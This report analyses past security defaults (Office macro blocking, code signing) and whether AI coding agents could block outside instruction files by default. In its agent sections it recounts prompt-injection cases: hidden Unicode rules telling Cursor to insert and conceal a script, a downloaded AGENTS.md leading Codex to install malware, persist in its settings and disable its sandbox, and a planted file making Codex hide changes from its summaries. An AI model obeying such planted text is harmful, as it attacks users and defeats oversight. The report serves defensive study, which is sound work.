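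Whether a document from a ZIP or RAR archive keeps the mark depends on the program that unpacks it, although Proofpoint says that these archives lose the mark in the same way. Wixey found that Windows' "Extract All" command copied the mark to the document inside, and that WinRAR and WinZip could too, sometimes only for certain file types. The free program 7-Zip added the option in version 22.00 but left it off by default. An attacker using a ZIP file therefore needed the victim to unpack it with a program that didn't copy the mark, which may be why ordinary archives rose less than disk images in the Sophos data.

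Many attackers stopped using Office documents. In one set of cases that Sophos handled in August 2022, a phishing email linked to a file-sharing site, which hosted a disk image named after the victim's company. The image contained a shortcut that ran a script, which loaded the malware. None of these steps used a macro that Office could block. At least ten of the groups that Proofpoint follows had begun using shortcuts since February, and The Record reports that state-backed groups from Russia and North Korea used them too.

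Wixey points out that each extra step in a long chain of this kind gives security software another chance to detect something and the victim another chance to stop. But people who had learned to be wary of macros may never have heard of a disk image.

Microsoft fixed part of the problem in November 2022. CyberScoop reports that prominent criminal groups then used ISO files much less, while use of shortcut files had already peaked in June and September. IBM suggests instead that better detection on users' computers probably forced attackers to give up disk images such as ISO files. Both may have contributed, since the fix and the better detection came at around the same time.

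### OneNote and a year of experiments

The next gap was in OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking application, which lets people embed files in a page. The macro block doesn't cover OneNote, and an embedded script isn't a macro anyway. B2B Cyber Security's *New scam by cybercriminals* describes Proofpoint's findings from December 2022 and January 2023. Attackers hid a malicious file behind a picture of a button, and a victim who double-clicked on the picture had only one warning to dismiss before the file ran.

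The method spread quickly. Proofpoint detected more than 50 OneNote campaigns in January 2023, according to a news report that silversurfer reposted on a security forum. That is nearly as many as the monthly number of VBA campaigns in 2021. CrowdStrike's *QakBot eCrime Campaign Leverages Microsoft OneNote Attachments* reports that well-resourced criminal groups adopted the method after smaller ones had tried it, and that people on criminal forums were advertising tools that made the files automatically. IBM says that by mid-2023 Microsoft had blocked embedded files with potentially dangerous extensions, so the gap stayed open for only about half a year after attackers discovered it.

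The use of other methods rose and fell over the same period. In HTML smuggling, the attacker sends a web page as an attachment, and the victim's browser assembles the malicious file from data in the page, so email scanners have no complete file to inspect. Trend Micro describes a version in which the page produced a ZIP file containing a disk image, which in turn contained a shortcut. HTML smuggling rose sharply between June and October 2022 and again in February 2023. From December 2022, several groups that break into companies and sell the access turned to PDF files, often containing a link to the next stage of the attack. IBM saw the same shift towards links and PDFs during 2023.

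Before the block, the criminal group that Proofpoint calls TA570 delivered malware almost exclusively through macros. Afterwards, it tried up to six different attack sequences in one month.

### ClickFix

From late 2024, attackers increasingly adopted ClickFix, the method the ClawHub attackers later used with their false prerequisites. Netskope's *ClickFix* describes the usual form. A web page shows a fake error message, browser update or CAPTCHA (a test to prove the visitor is human). The page tells the visitor to copy a command and paste it into the Windows Run box or a terminal. The command then downloads the malware, often a program that steals passwords.

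The mark-of-the-web offers little protection against ClickFix because the attack begins with a line of text on the clipboard, so Office has no document to check and email filters have no attachment to examine. Palmer (2026) reports in *ClickFix Now Cybercriminals' Favorite Malware Delivery Technique* that many security tools also treat the command as legitimate because the user entered it.

Getting someone to open the Run box, paste a command and press Enter takes more persuasion than getting them to click "Enable Content". Evidently enough people still do it to make the method worthwhile for attackers, although none of these reports includes the share of visitors who do.

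The best-known figure, from Microsoft's annual Digital Defense Report (2025), is that ClickFix accounted for 47% of attacks, but two articles in The Hacker News differ on what the percentage measures. *17,000 URLs Reveal How ClickFix Turns Trusted Websites Into Malware Traps* (2026) describes it as ClickFix's share of the 2025 cases in which Microsoft's Defender Experts, a monitoring service for business customers, looked at how attackers first got in. *Threat Actors Don’t Want Better Attacks. They Want Repeatable Ones* (2026) describes it as a share of the attacks in Microsoft's notifications.

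The 47% is therefore not a share of all break-ins. Microsoft's incident response team, which investigates breaches, found that phishing and social engineering of every kind started only 28% of them. The two teams see different customers at different stages of an attack. ClickFix may be very common among the attempts that a monitoring service catches early, but less common among the attacks that do serious damage.

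Figures from 2026 vary for similar reasons:

- The security company ReliaQuest found that ClickFix dominated malware delivery between March and May, as Palmer reports.
- Among the incidents that Cisco's Talos team handled, phishing was the leading way in, according to Palmer's *Phishing Dominates as Initial Entry Method for Cyber-Attacks* (2026).
- In the ransomware cases covered by Beazley Security's *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026) for July to September, 19% began with malware, mostly through ClickFix, and 28% with an exploited external service.
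- ClickFix ranked first worldwide in Netskope's data in the autumn, though it had fallen 31% from the previous period.

The top ten takeaways from Microsoft (2026) list ClickFix, phishing and impersonation among the ways attackers target people, but don't mention macros. Macros had been the most popular way in for years, so the list would probably have included them if they were still common. The omission doesn't measure how often macros are used, and some attackers surely still use them.

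The same pattern of block and bypass has already occurred with ClickFix. Apple added a macOS feature that scans commands pasted into Terminal and warns the user if one looks malicious. Attackers responded with web pages that open Apple's Script Editor instead and ask the victim to enter the command there. Palmer reports that they used this to deliver Atomic Stealer, the same malware that the ClawHub skills installed on Macs. Companies can go further than a warning by restricting access to the Run box, which ReliaQuest recommends alongside training.

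### Did the block reduce infections?

People who call the macro block a success may mean that it ended a technique, made attackers' work harder, or reduced infections. The evidence for each of these claims is very different.

The evidence comes close to showing that the block ended macros as a mass method of attack by email. Two companies with different kinds of data saw macro attacks begin to decline in 2022, and Proofpoint saw almost none by early 2023. Attackers' choice of replacements also points to the block as the cause. They had used disk images for years, but adopted them in large numbers just as Office was about to start blocking macros based on a label that disk images removed. A general loss of interest in macros wouldn't explain that choice. Macros can still work against companies that allow them and people who can be persuaded to tick "Unblock".

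There is fairly good evidence that blocking macros made attackers work harder for a while. A group that drops a method it has relied on for years and tries six others in a month is doing extra work. In May 2023, Computer Weekly's *MS macro-blocking has forced cyber criminals to innovate* reported that no consistent replacement had yet emerged. But this is an inference from attackers' behaviour, because nobody measured their spending or their number of victims per thousand emails. The extra work also shrinks once a new method spreads. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* describes attackers copying one another within weeks or months, and the OneNote tools on criminal forums would have made copying easier.

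Proofpoint's researchers thought it unlikely that any single technique would last as long as macros had. ClickFix has now been a leading method for about two years, which is much shorter than macros lasted but long enough to cast doubt on that forecast. Attackers may have had to keep experimenting only from 2022 until late 2024. Those experiments also meant more work for defenders, who had to recognise and block a new method every few months.

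None of these figures shows that infections fell. Proofpoint counted attempts, and Sophos counted files that its software had caught. IBM thought that blocking macros and dangerous OneNote attachments had changed the threat landscape "for the better". That may well be true, but IBM was judging attackers' methods and gave no number of victims avoided. Recent ransomware totals don't show the block's effect either. Beazley Security reports 38% more ransomware incidents in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but much else had changed in the four years since the macro block, and attackers were exploiting external services twice as often as in the previous quarter.

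Microsoft could have used the staggered rollout as a better test. Some companies got the block in July 2022 and others not until January 2023, which left more than five months in which to compare infections in the two groups. Differences between the groups could have skewed the comparison, because companies on the slower schedule may be larger and more cautious, and many had probably turned on the 2016 policy already. Even a rough comparison would have been more informative about harm than any count of campaigns, but Microsoft doesn't appear to have published one. The company declined to comment when The Record asked about the fall in macro attacks.

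## Could instruction files from outside be blocked by default?

The macro block worked because Windows labelled files from the internet and Office could switch off a document's macros while still showing the text. Project instruction files such as AGENTS.md also arrive from outside, in a folder the user wanted for other reasons. But few carry such a label, and they have no separate part to switch off.

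### What takes effect when an agent opens a folder

A folder can influence an agent through prose, which the model reads and may or may not follow, and through settings, which ordinary software applies without involving the model.

Anthropic describes what Claude Code loads from CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration". According to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026), since September 2026 Claude Code has also read AGENTS.md where there is no CLAUDE.md, in the folder where it starts and every folder above it. OpenAI's Codex reads AGENTS.md before doing any work, and the code editor VS Code includes the file automatically, according to Prompt Security.

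The settings are more like macros:

| What the folder contains | What it can do | Does the model have to cooperate? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md or Cursor's rules files | Guide how the agent works | Yes |
| Hooks | Run a command at a set moment, such as startup | No |
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) settings | Start a program that gives the agent extra tools | No |
| Environment settings | Change which copy of a program runs, or which server receives the agent's requests | No |
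| An editor's tasks.json | Run commands through the editor, sometimes as soon as someone opens the folder | No |

Attackers already use these settings. *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) describes a malicious tasks.json file submitted to VirusTotal in March. It came in a folder named "coding-challenge" and led to code that ran in memory. Antivirus engines missed it for several days. Google's analysts linked it to a known attacker and noted similarities to campaigns, often attributed to North Korea, that lure IT workers with technical tests.

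### What trusting a folder covers

Claude Code shows a trust dialog when someone starts an interactive session in a folder they haven't trusted before. According to Anthropic's documentation, MCP servers listed in the project's .mcp.json file have their own approval prompt.

Gemini CLI's folder-trust feature comes fairly close to a default block. According to Google's *Trusted Folders*, in an untrusted folder the agent doesn't connect to MCP servers or load custom commands, and it asks before using any tool, even if the user has turned such questions off. It also doesn't load files into the model's context from directories named in local settings, but that wording doesn't clearly cover an instruction file in the folder itself.

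A trust prompt doesn't protect the user if the folder's settings take effect before the user answers. Startup hooks in Claude Code had this problem, which is listed as CVE-2025-59536 in the public catalogue of software flaws. According to the security blog Security Horror (2026), the general pattern is that an agent applies a project's configuration, which can start commands, before the user has agreed to anything. Opening the project is then the same as running its author's program. Anthropic treated code that ran before the trust prompt as a bug, and in December 2025 it patched several ways this could happen.

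Fixing the order doesn't settle what the user has agreed to. In a report that *Before the First Prompt* (2026) dates to 3 August, Datadog Security Labs showed that a trusted project could run its own code in both Codex and Claude Code before the user typed anything. In Codex, the project's MCP settings started the attacker's program. In Claude Code, an environment setting changed where the computer looks for programs. When the agent then made a routine check with Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, it ran a fake copy from the project. Neither attack needed the model to respond or the user to approve a command.

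Codex makes users review hooks separately. But according to Datadog Security Labs' *Only the command-hook branch gets a second review*, they review the hook's definition, not the contents of the files it refers to. A hook that runs setup.sh looks the same to the reviewer whatever setup.sh does.

Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* explains that approving a folder in Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI also approves every later change to it. A developer who trusted a project in January won't get another trust prompt if a new contributor adds a malicious setting in June. The three vendors confirmed to Mindgard that this behavior is intended. Agents could ask again whenever a setting or instruction file changed, but busy projects change often, and the prompts would soon become routine.

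In automated runs, nobody is there to answer a trust prompt. According to Anthropic's August documentation, Claude Code's trust check is off in non-interactive runs with the -p option. Gemini CLI instead stops with an error if the folder is untrusted, according to Google's documentation. This is safer, but a company has to set up trust in advance for each automated job.

### Instructions that reviewers couldn't see

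People can review an instruction file only if they can see what is in it. In March 2025, the security company Pillar Security demonstrated an attack that hides instructions from reviewers, which it called the Rules File Backdoor. Rules files are the equivalent of AGENTS.md in Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Karliner (2025), in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, wrote a harmless-looking rules file that also contained instructions in invisible Unicode characters, which a model can read.

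Karliner then asked Cursor for a simple web page. Cursor added a script from an attacker-controlled site and didn't tell him. The hidden text had described the script as a security requirement and instructed the agent not to mention it. The characters were also invisible on the GitHub page where developers approve proposed changes, so a team could read the file carefully and still approve it without noticing the attack.

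Cursor replied on 6 March that the risk was the user's responsibility, and kept that position after Pillar sent more detail. GitHub replied on 12 March that users were responsible for reviewing Copilot's suggestions. On 1 May, GitHub began showing a warning on github.com for files with hidden Unicode text.

That warning helps people reading the file on GitHub's website, but it doesn't stop an agent from obeying a copy on someone's computer. An agent's maker could remove the characters before the text reaches the model. The filter would need exceptions, because some emoji and several languages, including Persian and Hindi, use invisible joining characters, and Arabic and Hebrew text sometimes needs invisible direction marks. But hardly anyone needs a long hidden passage in a rules file, so blocking those by default would cause few problems. Attackers could still write visible instructions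 that sound routine, like the backup line in the PowerPoint skill.

### An AGENTS.md among the downloads

In October 2026, Forever Security, which sells monitoring for AI agents, reported that it had stopped an agent on a customer's computer from installing a known malicious package called function-color. The instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* says that nobody knew how the file got there.

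The researchers showed one way it could have happened, in which a web page saves a file to Downloads without a click and sets both its name and its contents. David (2026) reports in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that the news site BleepingComputer tested this and found that Chrome, Edge and Firefox save such a file without asking by default, though they show a notification, while Brave asks first. The attack works only if someone then starts an agent in that folder, perhaps to tidy it up.

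When Forever ran the attacker's file in an isolated virtual machine, Codex followed it in more than 90% of attempts. Codex added an entry to its computer-wide settings so that the attacker's command would run again in later sessions in any folder. It also started a second copy of itself with approvals and the sandbox turned off. Most attempts used a harmless stand-in that opened the calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once.

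For Claude Code, the researchers wrote their own CLAUDE.md with an instruction to send requests through a supposed company server. KIberblick says that Claude Code changed the setting in about half of the attempts, but VPNLab.io's *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026) gives that figure for eventual code execution. Both report code execution within the same session in about a fifth of attempts. Because the two agents received different files, the results don't show how much more vulnerable Codex is to this kind of attack.

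The number of people exposed is also unclear. Forever says that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder, but its executive summary says that half is the share of companies whose employees use these assistants at all. Either way, the figure counts companies that bought monitoring for agents, not individual users.

OpenAI and Anthropic did not comment, according to VPNLab.io, though both advise people to start agents in a project's own folder. Forever Security thinks the vendors have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md in its folder is working as designed. That seems too generous. Microsoft also designed Word to run macros, and it later changed the default. Under the current rules, someone who trusted Downloads last month so that an agent could rename some photos has probably also approved any instruction file a website saves there today.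 An agent could refuse to load instruction files from Downloads, or at least ask about each new one.

### A mark-of-the-web for text

An origin label is easiest to use for the file in Downloads, because the file may already have one. Browsers on Windows normally attach the mark-of-the-web to text files too, and macOS has a similar quarantine label. Forever Security notes that operating systems won't run a downloaded program until the user approves it, but don't apply this protection to AGENTS.md because it isn't a program. An agent's maker could add a check for the label with fairly little code.

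Most project instruction files don't come through a browser, though. For other routes, today's labels would often be missing:

| How the text reaches the agent | Would it have a label? |
| --- | --- |
| A browser saves the file | Usually |
| Someone copies a repository with Git | No; Git copies contents and doesn't add a label |
| Someone unpacks a downloaded archive | Depends on the unpacking program |
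| Someone pastes the text into a new file | No |
| An agent edits a labelled file | Perhaps, if it changes the file in place |
| An agent copies the instructions into a new file | No |
| A program on the computer writes the file | No |
| The agent reads a web page directly | There is no file to label |

Git is the largest gap, since developers use it to get most shared code. When someone clones (copies) a repository, Git records the address it came from in .git/config. An agent could compare that address with a list of the company's own servers and treat repositories from anywhere else as outside material. This would take little effort, but an attacker who sends the whole folder can put any address in that file.

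An attack that Manifold Security found also depends on .git/config. Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* explains that this file can name a program for Git to run, and that an agent may start that program just by checking the project's status in the background. Cloning doesn't copy the sender's .git/config, but a ZIP archive, a shared drive or a USB stick can carry it. Files that arrive by these routes can also lose their origin labels.

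The address also identifies the server, not the author. A company's own repository can contain an AGENTS.md change that an outsider proposed and a reviewer accepted. A file written locally can also be unsafe. In an NVIDIA experiment summarised by daily.dev, a compromised software library detected that it was running inside Codex and wrote an AGENTS.md file. The file made Codex add a five-minute delay to programs and leave the change out of its summaries. A label based on origin would have marked this file as local. OpenAI concluded that the risk was not much greater than that of any compromised library. NVIDIA suggests monitoring AGENTS.md for unexpected changes, which would work here because it doesn't depend on knowing the file's origin.

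Even a correct label is lost once the agent loads the text, because the model receives only words. The harness could add a note that the next passage came from the internet, but the model would still have to decide how to treat it. Most agents ignored the general warning in the SKILLHARM tests, which suggests that a note alone wouldn't be enough.

The harness could instead keep the label outside the model. After loading outside text, it could refuse certain actions for the rest of the session, such as changing the agent's settings or contacting new servers. It would also have to label every file the agent then wrote, including the notes that Claude Code saves and loads in later conversations. Otherwise, an instruction could pass from a downloaded file into those notes and be loaded later without a label. But nearly every coding session reads something from outside, so almost everything would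 soon have the label, and users would want to turn the restrictions off.

Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra recommend that companies define which agent-facing files a repository may contain and have automated reviewers check those files before they are added. These measures don't trace where the text came from, but companies can adopt them now.

### How much approval prompts add

Once an agent has loaded a harmful instruction, an approval prompt may be the last chance to stop it. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent asks before it edits files or runs most commands. Anthropic lists ways to pre-approve common safe commands under the heading "Prompt fatigue mitigation", so it evidently sees the number of prompts as a problem.

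Users probably click through these prompts much as they did macro warnings, which is understandable. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, a user who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time and gets no sign of having been wrong. A high approval rate therefore doesn't prove that people are careless. To find out whether they are, researchers would have to mix harmful requests into ordinary work and measure how often people refuse them.

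The Downloads experiment is also inconclusive. KIberblick credits Claude Code's approval prompt with stopping the attack in half of the cases, but it also reports that Claude often declined to make the change. Claude itself, rather than the prompt, therefore stopped the attack in an unknown share of those cases.

Anthropic has largely stopped relying on users for these decisions. New sessions in the terminal and VS Code now start in Auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it judges unsafe. Repetition doesn't make the model less careful, as it can a person, but the model may lack the information to tell whether an unfamiliar server belongs to the company. An organisation can still set rules that forbid particular actions in every mode, although a rule against a command matches only the command as written.

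### What a stricter default would cost

An agent could ignore all instruction files and settings from outside and offer no button to override the block. This looks practical for settings that start programs. Software can recognise them by their format, as Office could recognise macros, and a developer who needs one can read it and then copy it into their personal settings. The block would mainly inconvenience teams that distribute hooks and MCP servers with their projects, but an administrator could exempt the company's own repositories.

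Blocking prose instructions would disrupt more work than blocking macros. Bontchev thought silent macro blocking was tolerable because people rarely exchanged macros, but tens of thousands of open-source projects distribute an AGENTS.md file. If that file were blocked, a contributor's agent would have to work out the project's rules from the code and would sometimes get them wrong. Maintainers would then have to deal with the bad contributions.

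Attackers could also get around the block by putting instructions in other obvious places, such as a project's README. This file introduces the project to human readers, but it often includes installation commands that agents follow. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) reports tests in which instructions hidden in READMEs got agents to send out sensitive data in up to 85% of cases. Blocking READMEs as well would leave agents of little use for working on those projects.

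Some instructions reach agents through websites rather than folders. Many sites publish a file called llms.txt to guide language models. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes a scan of 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors and other large companies. The researchers found 120 of these files that pointed to software packages or domain names nobody had registered. They registered a few of the names and uploaded packages that would contact their server. Within an hour, a machine had run one of the packages and contacted the server.

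The override would need protection from the agent, because an agent with the user's privileges can remove the mark-of-the-web with a command. Codex rewrote its own settings in the Downloads experiment, much as Melissa lowered Word's security level. To keep the agent from undoing it, the block has to be stored where the agent can't write, such as in settings that only an administrator can change. On a personal computer, where the user is also the administrator, changing those settings would have to require a separate account or a password.

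Approval prompts also interrupt work. Consultants at Software Mansion point out that an agent that needs approval for every potentially dangerous action can't run unattended for long, and unattended work is much of what people want from agents. A fixed block doesn't interrupt anyone, so for an overnight job, an agent that ignores a stranger's AGENTS.md and carries on may be more useful than one that stops to ask about it.

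## What does code signing prove, and how well has it worked?

An origin label records how a file arrived, and many ordinary operations remove it. A signature is harder to lose because it travels with the program, and it names a publisher rather than a website. Attackers have had more than twenty years to find ways around signing, and most of the evidence on how they did it comes from Windows.

### How a program gets its signature

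The public key that checks a signature doesn't reveal who holds the matching secret key. A certificate fills that gap. Kim, Kwon and Dumitras (2017), in *Certified Malware*, describe how signing works on Windows:

1. The publisher creates a pair of keys, a private one for signing and a public one for checking signatures.
2. A certificate authority, usually a company that sells this service, checks the publisher's identity. It then issues a certificate, a small file that contains the publisher's name and public key and carries the authority's own signature.
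3. The publisher computes the program's hash and signs it with the private key.
4. A timestamping authority can add a signed record of when this happened.
5. The publisher distributes the signature, certificate and timestamp with the program.

Windows checks that the signature matches the file and that the certificate leads back, directly or through other certificates, to an authority it already recognises.

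The timestamp matters because certificates expire, traditionally after one to three years. If a timestamp shows that the publisher signed a program while the certificate was valid, Windows keeps accepting the program after the certificate expires. Windows also keeps accepting malware signed this way, so authorities need a way to revoke certificates. They publish lists of revoked certificates and run servers that answer queries about individual ones.

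An invalid or missing signature doesn't necessarily stop a program from running. When Kim, Kwon and Dumitras tested Windows 7, 8.1 and 10, Windows warned about such programs when they were downloaded from the web, but the user could run them anyway. Copying the file from a USB stick avoided the warning, unless the program asked for administrator rights. Windows is stricter about drivers, the programs that control hardware, and has required signatures for them since Vista.

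A valid signature identifies the publisher only if the certificate authority properly checked the publisher's identity and nobody has stolen the signing key. Even then, it doesn't show that the program is safe.

### Signed software that nobody wants

A program with a genuine signature can still be harmful or unwanted. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, collected 3.2 million signed Windows programs that at least three antivirus engines had flagged. About 1.9 million had certificates from recognised authorities. Of these, 88% were potentially unwanted programs, such as adware and installers that add extra software.

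Publishers of such programs can often get certificates in their own names, because they aren't necessarily breaking the law. In issuing them, the authority has done its job correctly. This was already usual in 2015, when malware made up only 5% to 12% of signing abuse, according to Zhao and colleagues' summary of earlier research.

The name on a certificate can still be misleading. Zhao and colleagues found 251 certificates with the same public key but 89 different names, supposedly from 26 countries. All the programs signed with these certificates belonged to InstallCore, an adware platform that also obtained certificates and signed software for other developers.

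### Stolen and wrongly issued certificates

Most malware authors want a valid signature without giving their own name. To see how they got one, Kim, Kwon and Dumitras started with about 154,000 signed files in data from the antivirus company Symantec. They kept only files that at least 20 antivirus products flagged and that few products classed as merely unwanted. This left 325 pieces of malware, of which 189 had proper signatures, made with 111 certificates.

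The researchers concluded that attackers had stolen the keys for 72 of these certificates. Certificate authorities had issued another 27 to impostors, who used the names of real companies for 22 and shell companies for five. Five of the eight publishers who replied to the researchers hadn't known that anyone was misusing their certificates.

The count of stolen keys may be too high. The researchers generally treated a certificate as stolen if it had signed both harmless programs and malware, assuming that an impostor would have no reason to sign anything harmless. But *P wave of malicious code signing* (2024) describes criminals who, before selling a certificate, sign harmless software with it and upload the result to malware-scanning services to make sure nothing looks suspicious.

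In three other cases, attackers didn't need the signing key. A virus called Induc infected programmers' computers and inserted itself into whatever they compiled, so the publishers signed and distributed it themselves. Kim, Kwon and Dumitras traced it from 180 programmers' machines to about 93,000 others.

Many of the remaining 136 files had signatures copied from other programs. These are invalid, but they could still help an attacker. When the researchers added copied signatures to five known ransomware samples, 34 antivirus products missed at least one sample that they had detected without the signature. The products seem to have used signatures to decide which files to scan, without always checking that the signatures were valid.

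### Slow and incomplete revocation

In *The Broken Shield*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018) checked certificate authorities' revocation lists every day from April to September 2017, then looked up when antivirus companies had first detected malware signed with the newly revoked certificates. Revocation came an average of 171 days after detection. The median was 38 days, so a minority of very slow cases, the longest more than four years, raised the average. Industry rules gave authorities seven days to revoke a certificate, but only from when someone alerted them, and part of the delay may have come before that. However, the figures leave out certificates that authorities had not revoked.

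The authority also has to choose the date from which the revocation applies. Suppose an attacker steals a key and signs malware with it on 1 March. If the authority sets the revocation date at 1 April, the March malware remains valid. If it goes back to the day it issued the certificate, it also invalidates everything the real publisher ever signed. Kim and colleagues found 45 certificates with dates that were too late, which left 250 pieces of malware valid. (Their summary table gives 62 and 402.)

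Even a correct revocation has no effect if the computer doesn't receive it. When Windows couldn't reach an authority's revocation list or server, it accepted the certificate. This lets legitimate programs run when a computer is offline, but some of the lists had permanently disappeared.

The newer data show little improvement. Zhao and colleagues' collection included malware signed with 11,797 certificates from recognised authorities. The authorities had revoked 17.6% of those certificates. The 2017 study found a revocation rate of 24%, though among only 111 certificates. More than 91,000 of the newer malware files still passed Windows' signature check.

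Authorities can no longer revoke some of these certificates. An authority signs its revocation lists with a key that has its own certificate. When that certificate expires, one set of standards requires the authority to destroy the key, and it can then no longer produce a list that Windows will accept. Signatures on timestamped malware still stay valid. Zhao and colleagues call certificates in this state "ghost certificates", and 39% of the unrevoked certificates met the conditions for being one.

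### Buying a signature

Criminals can buy a certificate instead of stealing a key or impersonating a company themselves. In *Issued for Abuse*, Kozák, Kwon and colleagues (2018) studied four leading sellers, whose certificates seemed to come directly from the authorities, probably through shell companies or impersonation. An ordinary certificate cost $350 to $1,000, according to *The Broken Shield*. An extended validation (EV) certificate, for which the authority checks the company more thoroughly, cost $1,600 to $3,000. Zhao and colleagues give DigiCert's ordinary price for a one-year certificate as $539, so buyers of ordinary certificates could pay little or nothing extra for anonymity.

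The authorities have since tightened their rules, and publishers must now keep private keys on secure hardware. Publishers can also have a cloud service manage their certificates. Certificates from Microsoft's service, Artifact Signing, are valid for only 72 hours. Zhao and colleagues, whose data end in 2024, found so little abuse of Microsoft's certificates that they thought the company might be highly effective at preventing it.

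By May 2025, however, a criminal group was selling signatures from this service. Microsoft (2026) calls the group Fox Tempest and says it very likely used stolen American and Canadian identities to pass the checks. The group set up hundreds of Azure accounts and created more than a thousand certificates. Customers paid $5,000 to $9,000, uploaded their malware and got it back signed. One ransomware group disguised its malware as the Microsoft Teams installer and bought advertisements to reach people searching for the program.

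The service helped criminals infect thousands of machines, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026). In May 2026 Microsoft seized the group's website and took hundreds of its virtual machines offline. The group then tried to move its customers to another signing service.

A 72-hour certificate limits how long an attacker can sign new files, but a timestamped file stays valid after the certificate expires. The main benefit is probably that the authority can revoke the certificate without invalidating years of a real publisher's work. Attackers were also used to shorter-lived certificates. In Zhao and colleagues' data, 84% of the certificates that attackers obtained directly from authorities lasted about a year, compared with 29% of those on harmless software.

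Criminals were still getting signatures after the Fox Tempest operation. In November, Rogue Authority's *A signed “photo” that installs Python* (2026) described malware signed with another three-day Microsoft certificate, which Microsoft has since revoked. In December, the same blog's *A font with no letters* (2026) described a malicious program that attackers had signed under one person's name. After the authority revoked that certificate, they signed the same build under another name. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote both analyses. The security company Expel has linked 115 certificates to one criminal group since 2024.

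Attackers can also target the certificate authority itself. In April 2026, an attacker used DigiCert's customer chat to send its support staff malware disguised as a screenshot, SecurityWeek reports. The attacker got into the support portal and found codes for EV certificates that DigiCert had approved but not yet delivered. Cybersecurity Help's *DigiCert breach leads to theft of code signing certs* reports that DigiCert revoked 60 certificates, 27 of them directly linked to the attacker. The stricter checks that the named companies had passed did not prevent the theft, because the attacker took the certificates after those checks were complete.

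### Adding reputation or a scan

Windows and macOS don't rely on identity alone. Microsoft added reputation, and Apple added a scan before release:

| Design | Example | What an attacker needs | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity alone | The basic Windows signature check | A certificate from a recognised authority | Impersonation and stolen keys |
| Identity and reputation | Microsoft SmartScreen | A publisher or program with a good record | A stolen key comes with the owner's good record |
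| Identity and a prior scan | Apple notarization | An Apple developer account and a program that passes the scan | The scan can miss malware |

SmartScreen checks programs downloaded from the web and warns about those without an established reputation. This makes a newly invented company less useful to an attacker, but an honest new developer's program also gets warnings until enough people have used it. In 2017, publishers could avoid the wait by buying an EV certificate, which came with immediate reputation. That would have made EV certificates more valuable to criminals too, and may partly explain why they cost several times as much on the black market.

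Reputation works less well against stolen keys. Zhao and colleagues found that 78% of stolen certificates were still used to sign harmless software after the theft, so blocking those certificates would also block their real owners. Malware signed with stolen keys went undetected for an average of 66 days after signing, compared with 25 days for malware signed with certificates obtained under a stolen identity and 39 days for malware signed with certificates obtained under an invented one. These averages cover only a small part of the collection because the researchers could determine how attackers got the certificate in fewer than 5% of the malware cases.

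To notarize a Mac program, a developer signs it with a certificate from Apple and uploads it to Apple. Apple scans it automatically for malware and issues a ticket if it finds none. By default, macOS looks for the ticket when someone first opens a program downloaded from outside Apple's App Store. Apple can withdraw the ticket if the program turns out to be malicious.

Unlike the other two designs, Apple's includes a scan of the program before anyone runs it. But in 2020 Apple notarized installers for Shlayer, a common Mac adware program that posed as an Adobe Flash update, and had to revoke its approval. Attackers can also avoid the check. A program that someone downloads with a pasted Terminal command, as in the ClawHub attacks, normally has no quarantine label, so macOS doesn't look for a ticket.

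I can't find a sound way to rank SmartScreen and notarization by results. Windows and macOS differ in how many attackers target them and in what their users install, so infection rates would be weak evidence of which design works better.

### Signing in open-source registries

Programmers who share free code often have no company for a certificate authority to check, and many find it a burden to keep a private key safe for years. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, removes the need for a long-lived key. The signing tool creates a new key, and the developer logs in with an existing account, such as a Google or GitHub account. Sigstore then issues a certificate that names the account and is valid for about ten minutes. The tool signs the package and discards the key.

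Sigstore also records the signature in a public log that nobody can edit undetected. Someone who installs the package years later can use the log to check that the developer signed it while the certificate was valid. Developers can also search the log for signatures they didn't make, which might have alerted the five publishers in the 2017 study. Zhao and colleagues recommend similar logs for commercial certificate authorities.

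The log doesn't prevent misuse. Someone who takes over a developer's account can sign as that developer, and an attacker can use their own account to sign a malicious package. The person installing the package therefore has to know which account should have signed it. Otherwise, a valid signature shows only that somebody with an account signed the package.

*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) measured signing in Maven (for Java), PyPI (for Python), Docker Hub (for packaged applications) and Hugging Face (for machine-learning models). Signing was far more common on Maven, whose main registry requires it, than on the other three. In a quasi-experiment, the researchers also compared signing before and after events such as a policy change, a new tool or a publicised attack.

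The study found that the registry's policy had the most influence on signing. Requiring signatures increased their number, and dedicated tools improved their quality, but news of attacks had little effect. Package authors who had started signing tended to continue. A registry that wants signatures therefore probably has to require them and make signing easy. Even then, signatures protect users only if the software that installs packages checks them.

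### Has signing reduced attacks?

None of these studies shows that code signing has worked. Kim, Kwon and Dumitras wrote in 2017 that little was known about how far it prevents threats, and later measurements don't answer the question because they count malware that got a signature. To measure the benefit, researchers would also need to know how many attacks failed, or never started, because the attacker couldn't get a signature.

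Some indirect evidence suggests that signing makes attacks more expensive. Zhao and colleagues found that attackers used certificates from recognised authorities more after 2012, possibly because Windows had begun checking signatures more effectively. Fox Tempest's customers would probably not have paid thousands of dollars for signing if unsigned malware had worked just as well.

But those prices also reflect how much a signature helps the attacker. Some antivirus products skip signed files, and users see a company's name where they would otherwise see a warning. If nobody used signing, attackers would avoid the expense but lose these advantages, so the prices don't show whether signing makes users safer overall.

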